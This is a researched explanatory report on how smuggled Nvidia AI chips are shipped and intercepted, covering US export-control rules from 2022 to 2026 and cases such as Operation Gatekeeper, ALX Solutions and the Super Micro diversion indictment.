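# Interdiction and seizure of smuggled AI chips in transit

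## How AI chips are shipped and where they can be stopped

AI chips are processors that do very large numbers of calculations in parallel, which is most of what training and running an AI model involves. The American company Nvidia designs most of the powerful ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most capable chips to China, and for most of that time its policy has been to refuse. Smugglers have met part of the demand, and customs officers, police and prosecutors in the United States and Asia have tried to stop them. Interdiction is the physical part of that effort, in which any authority stops goods at any point on their way to a forbidden destination.

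How well interdiction can work depends on facts about freight, such as which documents travel with a crate and who may open it.

### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies them on the grounds that AI models trained on advanced chips can help a state design weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

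Whether a chip falls under the controls depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the chip in many of the smuggling cases, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,800. The first threshold was 4,800. Controlled chips have the classification number 3A090 and computers containing them have 4A090, with related numbers for some other equipment, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The exporter has to enter the right classification number in the shipping papers.

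The rules have changed often, and twice the government reversed itself over a particular chip.

- October 2022: BIS controlled chips that scored above 4,800 and also exchanged data with one another above a set speed. That covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered China the A800 and H800, versions with slower links, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recounts.
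- 17 November 2023: BIS dropped the link-speed test and reached down to compact chips scoring 1,600, which caught the A800 and H800. It extended the licence requirement to some 40 more countries, and to any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer itself sits. (BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement for such buyers still stood, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).) Nvidia designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, that fell outside the new limits.
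- January to May 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the whole world into three tiers for licensing. Four months later, under a new president, it announced that it would not enforce the rule.
- April to August 2025: The government told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 now needed a licence for China, and Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. In July it assured the company that licences would come after all, as Fortune (2025) reported. In August it approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Very little followed: Nvidia later put its H20 revenue under those licences at about $60 million.
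- 15 January 2026: BIS began to consider licences for the H200, which has the H100's processing score and faster memory, case by case. The conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chip must score below 21,000, an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country, and China may receive at most half as many units as US customers do. A 25 percent tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way.
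- August to November 2026: The first H200s reached the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences from their own government, as reported by James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive announced that the company had stopped shipping them.
- 19 November 2026: BIS required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exclusion for buyers that have US headquarters or a US parent. It also required one for chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that the exporter knows will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million, about 760 H100s. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and gave some shipments already en route a conditional 30 days' grace, as Morrison Foerster's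 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The November 2026 change is probably the largest of these for a customs officer. Before it, an American exporter could send H100s to an ordinary company in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, provided that the company had no Chinese parent and the exporter did not know that the goods would travel on. The offence was diversion, in which somebody intended to send goods bought for a permitted buyer on to a forbidden one. Such a shipment looked lawful, and inspecting it could not reveal that intention. Now the departure paperwork can show that a shipment has neither a licence nor a valid exclusion. The cases that came to light between 2024 and the autumn of 2026 all arose under the earlier rules.

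The H200 licences cut both ways. BIS kept its presumption of denial for H200s going to China from third countries, so a lawful one starts its journey in the United States with a laboratory test behind it. One leaving Kuala Lumpur for Shenzhen is almost certainly contraband. On arrival the distinction fades. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, put about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in, so finding an H200 there proves little. (That figure sits oddly with the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October. It would come to $4,000 a chip, far below any plausible price, so either Nvidia booked much of the stock in other periods or the count is too high.)

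### One server's journey

Most controlled chips travel inside AI servers, computers that typically hold eight of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, and a server builder mounts them on a board, adds ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supplies, and records the serial numbers. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over the server even if it never enters the country, because American technology was used to make it.

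The builder's own staff, not customs, check the sale. They see the order, the buyer's trading history and whatever the buyer tells them about a data centre. They have a legal reason to check carefully, because a seller who knows of a planned diversion commits an offence. But builders also sell through distributors, who sell to resellers and small cloud companies, and the checks become less thorough with each sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, proposed that exporters and owners notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership. Without a register of this kind, the builder's serial-number records can identify the first customer but are of little use for tracing later owners.

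BIS can demand a company's books and records at this stage. It can also make an end-use check, a visit to see whether the machines are where the buyer said they would be. Visits abroad depend on the host government, and the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed buyers in China.

A freight forwarder next books the cargo space and often files the export declaration for the seller. An American declaration lists the goods' description, value, classification number, final recipient and destination country. The forwarder usually has not packed the boxes and accepts most of this information without checking it. US prosecutors have alleged false entries in nearly every field. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarises cases in which dealers declared AI chips as "adapters" or as low-technology goods that need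 no licence, and named a forwarder as the final recipient, though forwarders normally only pass goods along. Chinese sellers have told reporters about shipments labelled as tea or toys, according to CNAS.

The US government's powers are widest at an American airport. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section for export controls allows the Commerce Department to inspect, search, detain and seize controlled goods and the vehicles and aircraft carrying them. BIS has its own armed agents to do this. US Customs and Border Protection works under older laws. Its officers may seize and detain goods when they have probable cause to believe that someone is exporting them illegally, according to the laws quoted in Learn Export Compliance's *Adding Injury to Insult*. Probable cause means a reasonable belief based on facts, well short of proof.

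An officer can learn more about a shipment by going from the declaration to an X-ray to opening the crate. The declaration contains only what the shipper chose to write, but she can compare it with other records. A company founded last month, or a "final recipient" that is itself a forwarder, is a reason to hold the cargo. An X-ray image shows shapes and densities, so it would expose steel cases full of circuit boards and heat sinks that were declared as toys. It can't reliably distinguish an H100 server from an uncontrolled server of similar build. To do that, somebody has to open the crate, read the model and serial numbers and, if a dealer has replaced the labels, look at the parts inside. The serial number is useful because the builder can look up who bought the machine.

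Officers cannot do this for every crate of electronics, so they rely heavily on information about which ones to check. Morrison Foerster notes that investigations begin with routine cargo detentions, end-use checks and whistleblowers. Money is also a constraint. CNAS compared BIS's enforcement budget of about $55 million a year with some $140 million in likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases. Congress has since raised the agency's overall budget by 23 percent for 2026.

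The US government keeps some authority over a shipment after take-off. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Return or unloading of cargo at direction of BIS* allows US officials with reasonable grounds to suspect a violation to order a carrier to return or unload a shipment, even when the carrier's agent is in a foreign country. An airline that wants to keep flying to the United States has good reason to obey, but a small trucking firm carrying the goods onward from a transit airport may have no such reason.

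The server then lands at a transit airport, say in Malaysia or Singapore, for transshipment, which is the transfer of cargo for its final leg, often with new paperwork. American agents have no power to open crates there, but they can share what they know with local customs and ask for help. The local customs service acts under its own country's law, so it needs a local offence, such as a false declaration or a missing permit. The cargo may also sit in a free trade zone, an area of the port or airport where goods in transit stay outside the ordinary import procedures. The customs officer there may see only the new paperwork. A shipment declared in the United States as a server for a Malaysian company can be declared as something else when it leaves Malaysia, and each declaration looks unremarkable until someone compares the two.

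To address this break, Harithas proposed in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* that sellers be required to use approved logistics firms, named at the point of sale. These firms would use digital waybills and report to BIS any consignment that failed to arrive on time, so that BIS could send someone to investigate promptly. This would shorten the delay before anyone noticed a diversion, but would not by itself stop the shipment.

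Customs officers at the end of the route, in Hong Kong and mainland China, do not enforce American export law, though they have held chips back for Beijing's own reasons, as they did with the H200s. Once a smuggled server is running in a Chinese data centre, the authorities that want to seize it cannot reach it.

### Weight, price and the choice of aircraft

According to CNAS, one smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. That is $50,000 a chip, or $400,000 for an eight-chip server. Nvidia's own eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, or about 170 with packaging, so the goods are worth roughly $3,000 a kilogram before packaging. The table compares them with two bulky goods that are often smuggled, using round, illustrative prices.

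| Cargo | Assumed price | Value per kilogram | Weight of $120 million worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | $70 a barrel | about $0.50 | about 230,000 tonnes |
| Cigarettes | $5 a pack | about $200 | about 600 tonnes |
| H100 servers | $400,000 each | about $3,100 | about 39 tonnes |

The oil would fill most of a supertanker, and the cigarettes would fill about fifty shipping containers. The 300 servers would weigh about 51 tonnes with packaging, around half of what one large cargo plane can carry. A dealer could also split them into smaller shipments. Ten servers are worth $4 million, weigh under two tonnes crated, and fit on a few pallets, among the many that an airport handles in a night.

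Smuggled AI chips mostly travel by air because it is fast and costs little relative to their price. At a freight rate of $6 a kilogram, sending a crated server by air costs about $1,000, or 0.25% of its price. Sea freight would save most of that but add weeks in which the server loses value, the buyer cannot use it, and investigators might track it down. Some chips may well go by ship, and stopping a ship at sea raises separate legal questions, but officers are most likely to find smuggled chips at cargo terminals.

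A smuggled AI server looks like ordinary cargo. It is legitimate merchandise in most of the airports it passes through, and it travels in the same kind of crate as a web server or a network switch. Cocaine is worth more by weight, but it is illegal nearly everywhere and a dog can smell it. A server is contraband only because of where it is going and who will own it there.

### What happens to goods and people afterwards

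Detention, seizure and forfeiture are different legal steps, though news reports often use the terms interchangeably. Detention is the mildest. Officers hold the goods while they make inquiries, but the owner still owns them, and officers may well release them if the papers are in order. Seizure takes the goods into state custody. Forfeiture transfers ownership to the state by legal process. In the United States, an agency can often complete a forfeiture itself if nobody contests it, and a smuggler has an obvious reason not to come forward as the owner. If someone does contest it, a court decides.

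American law allows the seizure and forfeiture of goods caught on the way out and, since 1953, according to the notes to the U.S. Code, of goods already exported illegally and the vessel or aircraft that carried them. In practice, this power cannot be enforced against a server in Shenzhen. A court can still order the forfeiture of money, so a large forfeiture figure in a press release may not include any chips.

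Authorities can prosecute people and companies without having the chips. BIS brings civil cases, which end in fines or the loss of export privileges. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, in which it must prove that the accused acted wilfully, and the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Invoices, bank transfers and messages are enough to convict someone whose last shipment arrived years ago, which may deter other dealers but doesn't recover the chips.

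### Caught is not the same as stopped

The interception rate should be kept separate from the detection rate. The interception rate is the share of smuggled goods that somebody physically stops before delivery. The detection rate is the share that authorities or reporters ever learn about, including after delivery.

Suppose a dealer sends ten shipments of eight servers each to China. Nine arrive, and officers acting on a tip stop the tenth. They search the dealer's office and find invoices for the other nine. They know about all 80 servers, so the detection rate is 100 percent. They hold only eight, so the interception rate is 10 percent, and the other 72 servers, with 576 H100s, are in use in China. If the tip had reached them a week later, the detection rate would still be 100 percent, but the interception rate would be zero. A headline about "a network that smuggled 80 servers" could describe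 either case.

If each shipment has an independent 10 percent risk of being stopped, the chance that officers stop at least one is 65 percent over ten shipments (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 88 percent over twenty. A dealer who keeps shipping will very probably have one stopped eventually, but on average nine will arrive first. He can cover the loss of a tenth of his stock by charging about 11 percent more, but a seizure can also lead to his arrest, which higher prices don't offset.

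## Stopped before leaving the United States: Hao Global and ALX Solutions

In February 2025, US agents in Atlanta detained a shipment of AI chips that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, was trying to export. Eighteen days later he was moving more chips by a different route, much as the dealer in the calculation above would.

Hsu and his company, Hao Global, are at the centre of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that federal prosecutors in Houston made public on 8 December 2025. The investigation produced an unusually full record of agents stopping chips at the point of export. Hsu has pleaded guilty. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty, and this section's account of them relies on sworn allegations by two BIS special agents, O'Neill (2025) against Gong and Fox (2025) against Yuan, each in a filing titled *Criminal Complaint*.

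### How Hsu bought the chips

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 but did nothing with it for ten years. In October 2024 he began using a vacant office suite with a fake address to order AI chips, according to *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China*, a local report on the court papers by Covering Katy News. By May 2025 he had ordered $160.8 million worth and paid for $53 million of it. He had received more than $50 million by wire transfer from China. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reported that the US Attorney in Houston, Nicholas Ganjei, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

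The seller was Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China, a news magazine that reviewed Hsu's plea agreement, put the full order at just over 7,000 H100s and H200s. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the first batch was for a user inside the United States. A sale between two American companies needs no export licence or export declaration, so customs officers have nothing to inspect until someone takes the goods to an airport. Lenovo says it made an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who lied about his identity and paperwork. The Wire China found no sign in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

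Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the question to ask was whether a server builder in Lenovo's position could have caught Hsu. An eight-figure first order from a company that had been idle for ten years does seem like something a careful seller would question. In *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), the law firm Arnold & Porter advised sellers to consider asking even American buyers for certificates naming the end user. A certificate would have given prosecutors more evidence, but it probably would have done little to stop Hsu. He had already acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the country without a licence, and would presumably have signed a certificate as well.

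Hsu's first batch was 60 H100 baseboards, for $10.8 million. A baseboard is the circuit board that carries the AI chips inside a server. Each of these held eight, so Hsu was buying 480 chips at about $22,500 each. He travelled to North Carolina on 12 November 2024 to inspect the baseboards and described them in the shipping papers as "Computer Servers". They left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong without being stopped.

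The next customer was a Hong Kong logistics company, which The Wire China identified as Fortune Global. It wired Hsu $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same sum as a deposit on 300 more baseboards, priced at $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. The first 32 boards got as far as Atlanta, where BIS agents stopped them on 24 February. The shipping information was "incorrect and misclassified", according to the court papers quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. At the average price of the order, those boards were worth about $6 million and carried 256 chips. (Covering Katy News counted 32 chips, evidently taking each board for one.)

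### New labels, and two months of false declarations

Hsu then began using a group of warehouses around New York. On 14 March he scheduled another pickup at Lenovo's distribution centre, and the chips reached a New York warehouse the next day. The firm running the warehouse took its orders from a logistics company in China. The orders gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but, unusually, not their contents.

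Before each shipment moved on, a few men came to "test and inspect" it. O'Neill alleges that Gong, who owned a small technology company in Brooklyn, had hired them to cover Nvidia's labels with new ones reading "SANDKYAN", a brand that agents could find no trace of. Gong organised the work in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". One worker told agents that he had done four or five such jobs for cash or cheques, and that he had seen videos about the export restrictions and suspected the work was "not a good thing".

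A New York shipping company then exported the goods as "adapter groups", "adapter modules" or "adapter boards". In declarations filed from 12 March until at least 13 May, it stated that no licence was required, left the classification number blank and gave an air freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination. It named a Colorado company as the exporter. Agents who went to that company's address found a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and they could find no valid bank account or business activity for it. A March bill of lading for three pallets of "Sandkyan" goods listed the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient.

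An officer who compared these filings with other records would have had several reasons to open a crate, but the complaints do not indicate that anyone did. By May, the evidence had been in the government's export database for two months. Agents searched the database for the shipping company's name that month, after an informant had pointed them to the warehouse.

### From the tip to the detention

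On 10 May 2025 agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse that were bound for China. That day they interviewed a representative of the firm running the warehouse, who gave them photographs and said that 14 pallets were on site, 26 more were on the way and two men would come to inspect them on 12 May. It is not clear who gave the tip. Grunewald describes the source as someone who came forward "out of the goodness of their heart", and favours a bill in Congress that would reward people who report export violations.

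A Mandarin-speaking undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse on 12 May and watched two men replacing labels. One said this was for "export purposes" and then declined to discuss it further. When the agent returned with a colleague the next day, all the pallets from the first visit had SANDKYAN labels. Someone had also taped over the anti-tampering seals, and the agents took everything away.

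The agents had only days to intercept the goods. According to a timeline the suspects later wrote for themselves, the goods had arrived in warehouses between 2 and 11 May. On 29 April, the labelling crew had reported finishing 60 units, apparently baseboards, at the same New Jersey address. Those units had presumably gone by the time the agents came. If each carried eight chips, they held 480 in total.

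### What the suspects did next

The agents did not announce themselves, and the owners concluded that a thief had taken the chips. Members of a group chat pressed one of the labellers for surveillance footage and the vehicles' licence plates. On 20 May a man connected with the buyers contacted the undercover agent, whom he took for the thief, and offered $1 million for the goods, but he wanted his own people to check them first.

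Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company that had close ties to the Hong Kong buyer. Fox alleges that Yuan found the six inspectors, at least four of them his own company's employees, and agreed to keep them from mentioning China. On 27 May, while agents watched, the inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against a list with photographs of the relabelled boards. The $1 million then arrived in a Houston bank account that the US government had set up. Three trucks came for the chips the next morning, and BIS agents, now acting openly, detained the goods.

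The agents held the chips quietly for two weeks and so obtained an inventory written by the owners, the names of six people, a payment to trace and many messages. Fox dates Yuan's entry into the conspiracy to about 21 May, eight days after the government took possession of the chips. Much of the case against him therefore concerns chips that could no longer reach China.

The open detention produced more evidence. On 3 June BIS sent a formal notice to a lawyer from a Chinese firm, who said he represented the owner, a second Colorado company. A shell company can claim detained goods if its documents are convincing, so the suspects began producing some. One of them circulated a memo on which company should pose as the buyer, conceding that the Colorado company would not withstand close scrutiny by BIS, suggesting that they build it a simple website, and noting that there was no way to explain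 100 of the H200s and 29 motherboards. Yuan replied in a voice message that some of the dates would be wrong and that manipulating the documents would be "quite obvious". Prosecutors treat the exchange as planning to deceive BIS, though a defence lawyer could point to Yuan's reluctance.

Agents also had an informant inside Yuan's company. In late May he told them that 85 A100s were in its office in Sterling, Virginia. He removed the Nvidia labels as instructed and gave them to the agents, who followed the pallet to a New Jersey warehouse that normally handled only imports. There the pallet was labelled as "contactor controllers", a kind of industrial switch, and had a packing slip for a company in Germany. Within three days of the agents' visit, the paperwork had changed and the pallet was booked to fly to Taiwan on 8 June. BIS told the freight forwarder on 6 June that it was detaining the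 shipment, and four days later agents opened all 26 boxes.

### What agents took, and what got through

The totals below cover the known detentions. The chip counts assume eight chips per board or server, and the Atlanta value comes from the price of Hsu's order.

| Where and when | Goods | Chips | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 24 February 2025 | 32 baseboards | 256 | about $6 million |
| New Jersey, 13 May 2025 | 134 baseboards, 31 servers, 140 loose H200s | about 1,460 | about $30.3 million |
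| Air freight from Newark, 6 June 2025 | 85 A100s | 85 | about $0.7 million |
| Total | | about 1,800 | about $37 million |

In New Jersey, 91 of the baseboards carried H200s and 20 carried A100s. Agents could not identify the other 23 because of the altered labels. The count of loose H200s is also a little uncertain, since Fox lists 14 boxes of ten, 140 in total, but the suspects' memo mentions 100.

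The official total is higher. The headline of the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the seizure of more than $50 million "in advanced GPUs", but the text describes the same sum as "Nvidia technologies and cash". The second description fits the court papers better. The hardware comes to about $37 million and the ransom to another $1 million, so at least $12 million must be other money or goods that neither complaint lists. For the value of the chips alone, $37 million is the safer figure.

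Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News. That is roughly 2,200 H100s and H200s at Hsu's prices. The estimate is consistent with his purchases, because he paid Lenovo $53 million, or at least $60 million by Fox's account, and lost $6 million worth of chips in Atlanta.

Some accounts credit the authorities with stopping far more chips, but most of these were probably orders that Lenovo never filled, since Hsu had paid for only about a third of what he ordered. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reposted a local news story, says the authorities kept roughly another $100 million in chips from leaving the country, and Covering Katy News says they stopped the whole $160 million. The investigation did end the unfilled purchases, but officers never had those chips in their possession.

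The $37 million in detained hardware and the $50 million that got through would give an interception rate of about 42 percent. The real rate was probably lower, because the $50 million covers only what Hsu bought. At least some of the New Jersey pallets came from a retailer in Massachusetts, and nobody has published a figure for what the other suppliers had already sent. Of Hsu's own shipments, about 11 percent were stopped in Atlanta, plus whatever part of the New Jersey goods was his.

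These are small quantities for a leading AI company, which trains its models on hundreds of thousands of chips. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that shipments of this size might matter more to research institutes or military users, who generally run simulations on smaller clusters. Nvidia disputes that the Chinese military needs its chips.

### ALX Solutions

In August 2025, four months before Gatekeeper became public, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, both 28, over exports by their company, ALX Solutions of El Monte, California. The Department of Justice alleges in *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* that the pair exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a licence over nearly three years. According to the department, ALX was founded shortly after the October 2022 controls took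 effect, and investigators identified a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

None of those companies had paid ALX. The money came from Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. An airport officer could have seen that the goods were going to forwarders, but only the bank records showed who was paying.

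It is unclear whether customs stopped any of the 21 shipments. The Justice Department says that ALX "sent" the December shipment under a false label and that it contained chips needing a licence for China, but does not mention an interception. *U.S. Bust Snares Duo Behind Secret GPU Pipeline Feeding China's AI Factories*, from the hardware news site Wccftech, reports that customs officers at Long Beach caught a mislabelled pallet that month and that investigators traced its serial numbers through a database of Nvidia's sales partners. That would explain how the government knew what was inside, but so would the supplier's invoices, and the report deserves some caution because the official account omits the interception. If the report is right, officers stopped at most one of the 21 shipments, or under 5 percent.

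How investigators found the earlier shipments is better established. They went back through export records, business records and company websites. An exporter's past declarations stay on file, so once one shipment looks suspicious, agents can look up every earlier declaration made under the same name. Investigators did the same with the New York shipping company in Gatekeeper. In the ALX case, they also searched the company's office and took the defendants' phones in the week before the charges became public. On the phones they found messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. The chips had left long before the search. The alleged exports continued until July 2025, so even if officers did catch the December pallet, it took another seven months to shut the company down.

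Tech.az's *U.S. Department of Justice Charges ALX Solutions for Illegal Export* reports that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from the server builder Super Micro between August 2023 and July 2024, which were declared as being for customers in Singapore and Japan. The Decoder, drawing on Reuters, reported that US officials could not find the listed recipient in Singapore of one shipment worth $28.4 million.

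A magistrate judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and scheduled a detention hearing for Yang.

In a similar case in Tampa, Florida, agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s after the accused had already exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

### The H200 decision and the Houston trial

On the day prosecutors unveiled Gatekeeper, Ganjei warned that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology". Hours later, President Trump announced on social media that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. H200s made up well over half of the chips agents took from the New Jersey warehouse.

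Nvidia welcomed the decision. Trump promised conditions to protect national security but did not specify them. Eight Democratic senators objected that the H200 was far better than anything China could make and that selling it would give up America's main advantage in AI. Senator Mark Warner, another Democrat, called the administration's export policy "haphazard and transactional".

The prosecutions and the sales policy are separate issues, and it's possible to support both. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, told CyberScoop that the department had to enforce the law as it stood when the men acted, and that anyone who wants controlled sales to China should also want smugglers in court, because chips sold on the black market go to unknown users for unknown purposes. Her argument seems right, if limited, because a licence that the government might grant in 2026 doesn't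 legalise a 2025 shipment for which nobody had applied for one.

Lawyers for one of the two defendants argued that records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help show their client's innocence. In early June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material on the subject, after indicating that he would dismiss the case if they did not, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). He reasoned that the president and the Justice Department together form the branch of government that prosecutes. The department replied that the communications were privileged. On 15 June, the day the trial was due to begin, Hoyt reversed himself, deciding that prosecutors had already disclosed enough, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported. He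 also postponed the trial without setting a new date.

The policy change nearly ended the case against Gong and Yuan but instead helped to delay it. Prosecutors still have to persuade a jury that exporting H200s to China was a serious offence even though the president has since approved their sale. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise such cases at the Justice Department, suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer to testify that the president's remarks had not changed the rules in force at the time.

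Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, before any of this could affect their case. Ganjei described the result as the first conviction in an AI diversion case. Hsu agreed to cooperate in return for a possible reduction in his sentence, and the court set sentencing for 18 February 2026. He faced up to ten years in prison on the smuggling charge.

The decision did not stop new prosecutions either. Dennis counted eleven people charged in four cases between November 2025 and October 2026, involving roughly $974 million in chips and servers. The Super Micro indictment was the largest of these cases. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China.

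The larger effect may be on which chips people smuggle. The Wire China expected legal H200 sales to reduce smuggling of that chip, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained under the ban. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained its latest AI model on Blackwell chips. BIS has also had fewer experienced people to look for such chips, as it has steadily lost staff since the start of 2025.

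## Delivered before the arrests: the Super Micro and Singapore cases

In two larger cases, the arrests came after the servers had gone, whereas agents reached the New Jersey warehouse while the pallets were still in it. Federal prosecutors in New York allege that a front company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers from Super Micro, a Californian server builder, and passed most of them on to China. Police in Singapore have charged four people and four companies over servers that local firms bought, allegedly by lying about who would use them. When they brought the charges, neither government announced that it had recovered any servers.

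### The orders from Company-1

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the New York indictment, which prosecutors unsealed on 19 March 2026. Yih-Shyan Liaw, known as Wally, co-founded Super Micro in 1993, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". The indictment refers to the company only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Super Micro has confirmed its links to all three. Liaw denies the charges. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026.

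According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, what to order. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China. The defendants, the brokers and Company-1 used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers to order and where in China to send them.

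American customs officers had very little evidence of smuggling. The New York shipping company in Operation Gatekeeper had called its chips adapters and left the classification number blank. But Super Micro was moving its own products between its own sites when it shipped servers to Taiwan, and its export declarations could have been accurate in every field. Under the rules of the time, an ordinary company in Taiwan or most of Southeast Asia could receive such servers without a licence. The alleged lies were in the sales records, which named Company-1 as the end user, and the unmarked boxes appeared only on the last leg, outside the United States.

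News reports put the size of the scheme at either $2.5 billion, which is what Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025, or $510 million, which covers only servers that prosecutors say went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Dennis's total of $974 million for four cases must include the $510 million figure. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI that estimates how many chips smugglers have moved, quotes the indictment's allegation that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered ended up in China. The value of what reached China is therefore probably between the two figures.

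Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion in servers contained roughly 80,000 chips, half of them B200s from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Together they would have the computing power of about 141,000 H100s. Its model assumes that between half and all of the servers, by value, were diverted to China, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips. Even 40,000 would be useful to a leading AI company. In the Hsu case, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, somewhat fewer than the value of his shipments suggested.

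The $510 million alone would come to some 16,000 chips in 2,000 servers, at Epoch AI's average price. With packaging, they would weigh about 350 tonnes if each weighed as much as an H100 server, enough to fill three or four large cargo planes in roughly three weeks. (An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" in all, which is hard to square with $2.5 billion, or with the thousands of replicas that the defendants allegedly needed to stand in for them.)

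Prosecutors have not named Company-1 or its customers. People familiar with the matter identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several buyers, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Alibaba said it had no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg's reporters could not reach OBON. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba of wrongdoing.

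### Why the checks failed

Super Micro's compliance staff correctly flagged Company-1 at least three times. Company-1 brought in nearly $100 million in the quarter to June 2024 and was at one point Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer. Its sudden growth led Super Micro to audit it and pause shipments in October 2024. Shipments resumed, and the compliance team briefly paused them again in April 2025, but the $510 million worth of servers began moving to China late that month.

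Bloomberg found that OBON's imports of AI servers climbed steeply that spring, just before BIS's AI Diffusion Rule was due to require permits for AI chips going to Thailand. The rush could have been innocent, since an honest Thai cloud company would also have hurried to buy before the deadline.

The holds did not last because people with authority in the company wanted the sales to go ahead. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang took steps to remove the holds and undermine the reviews. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a close reading of the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Bloomberg reported that Company-1 paid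 for one of the auditors to be entertained off site during the August 2025 audit.

A compliance officer who doubts an outside customer can normally ask the sales staff what they know. In this case, the head of business development, who was also a founder and a director, allegedly organised the scheme.

The auditors who did visit saw warehouses full of what looked like Super Micro servers. The defendants had allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas in place of machines already in China. Counting boxes and reading the serial numbers on stickers would not have caught the substitution. An auditor would have had to open a sample of the machines, switch them on and read the serial numbers from the hardware itself.

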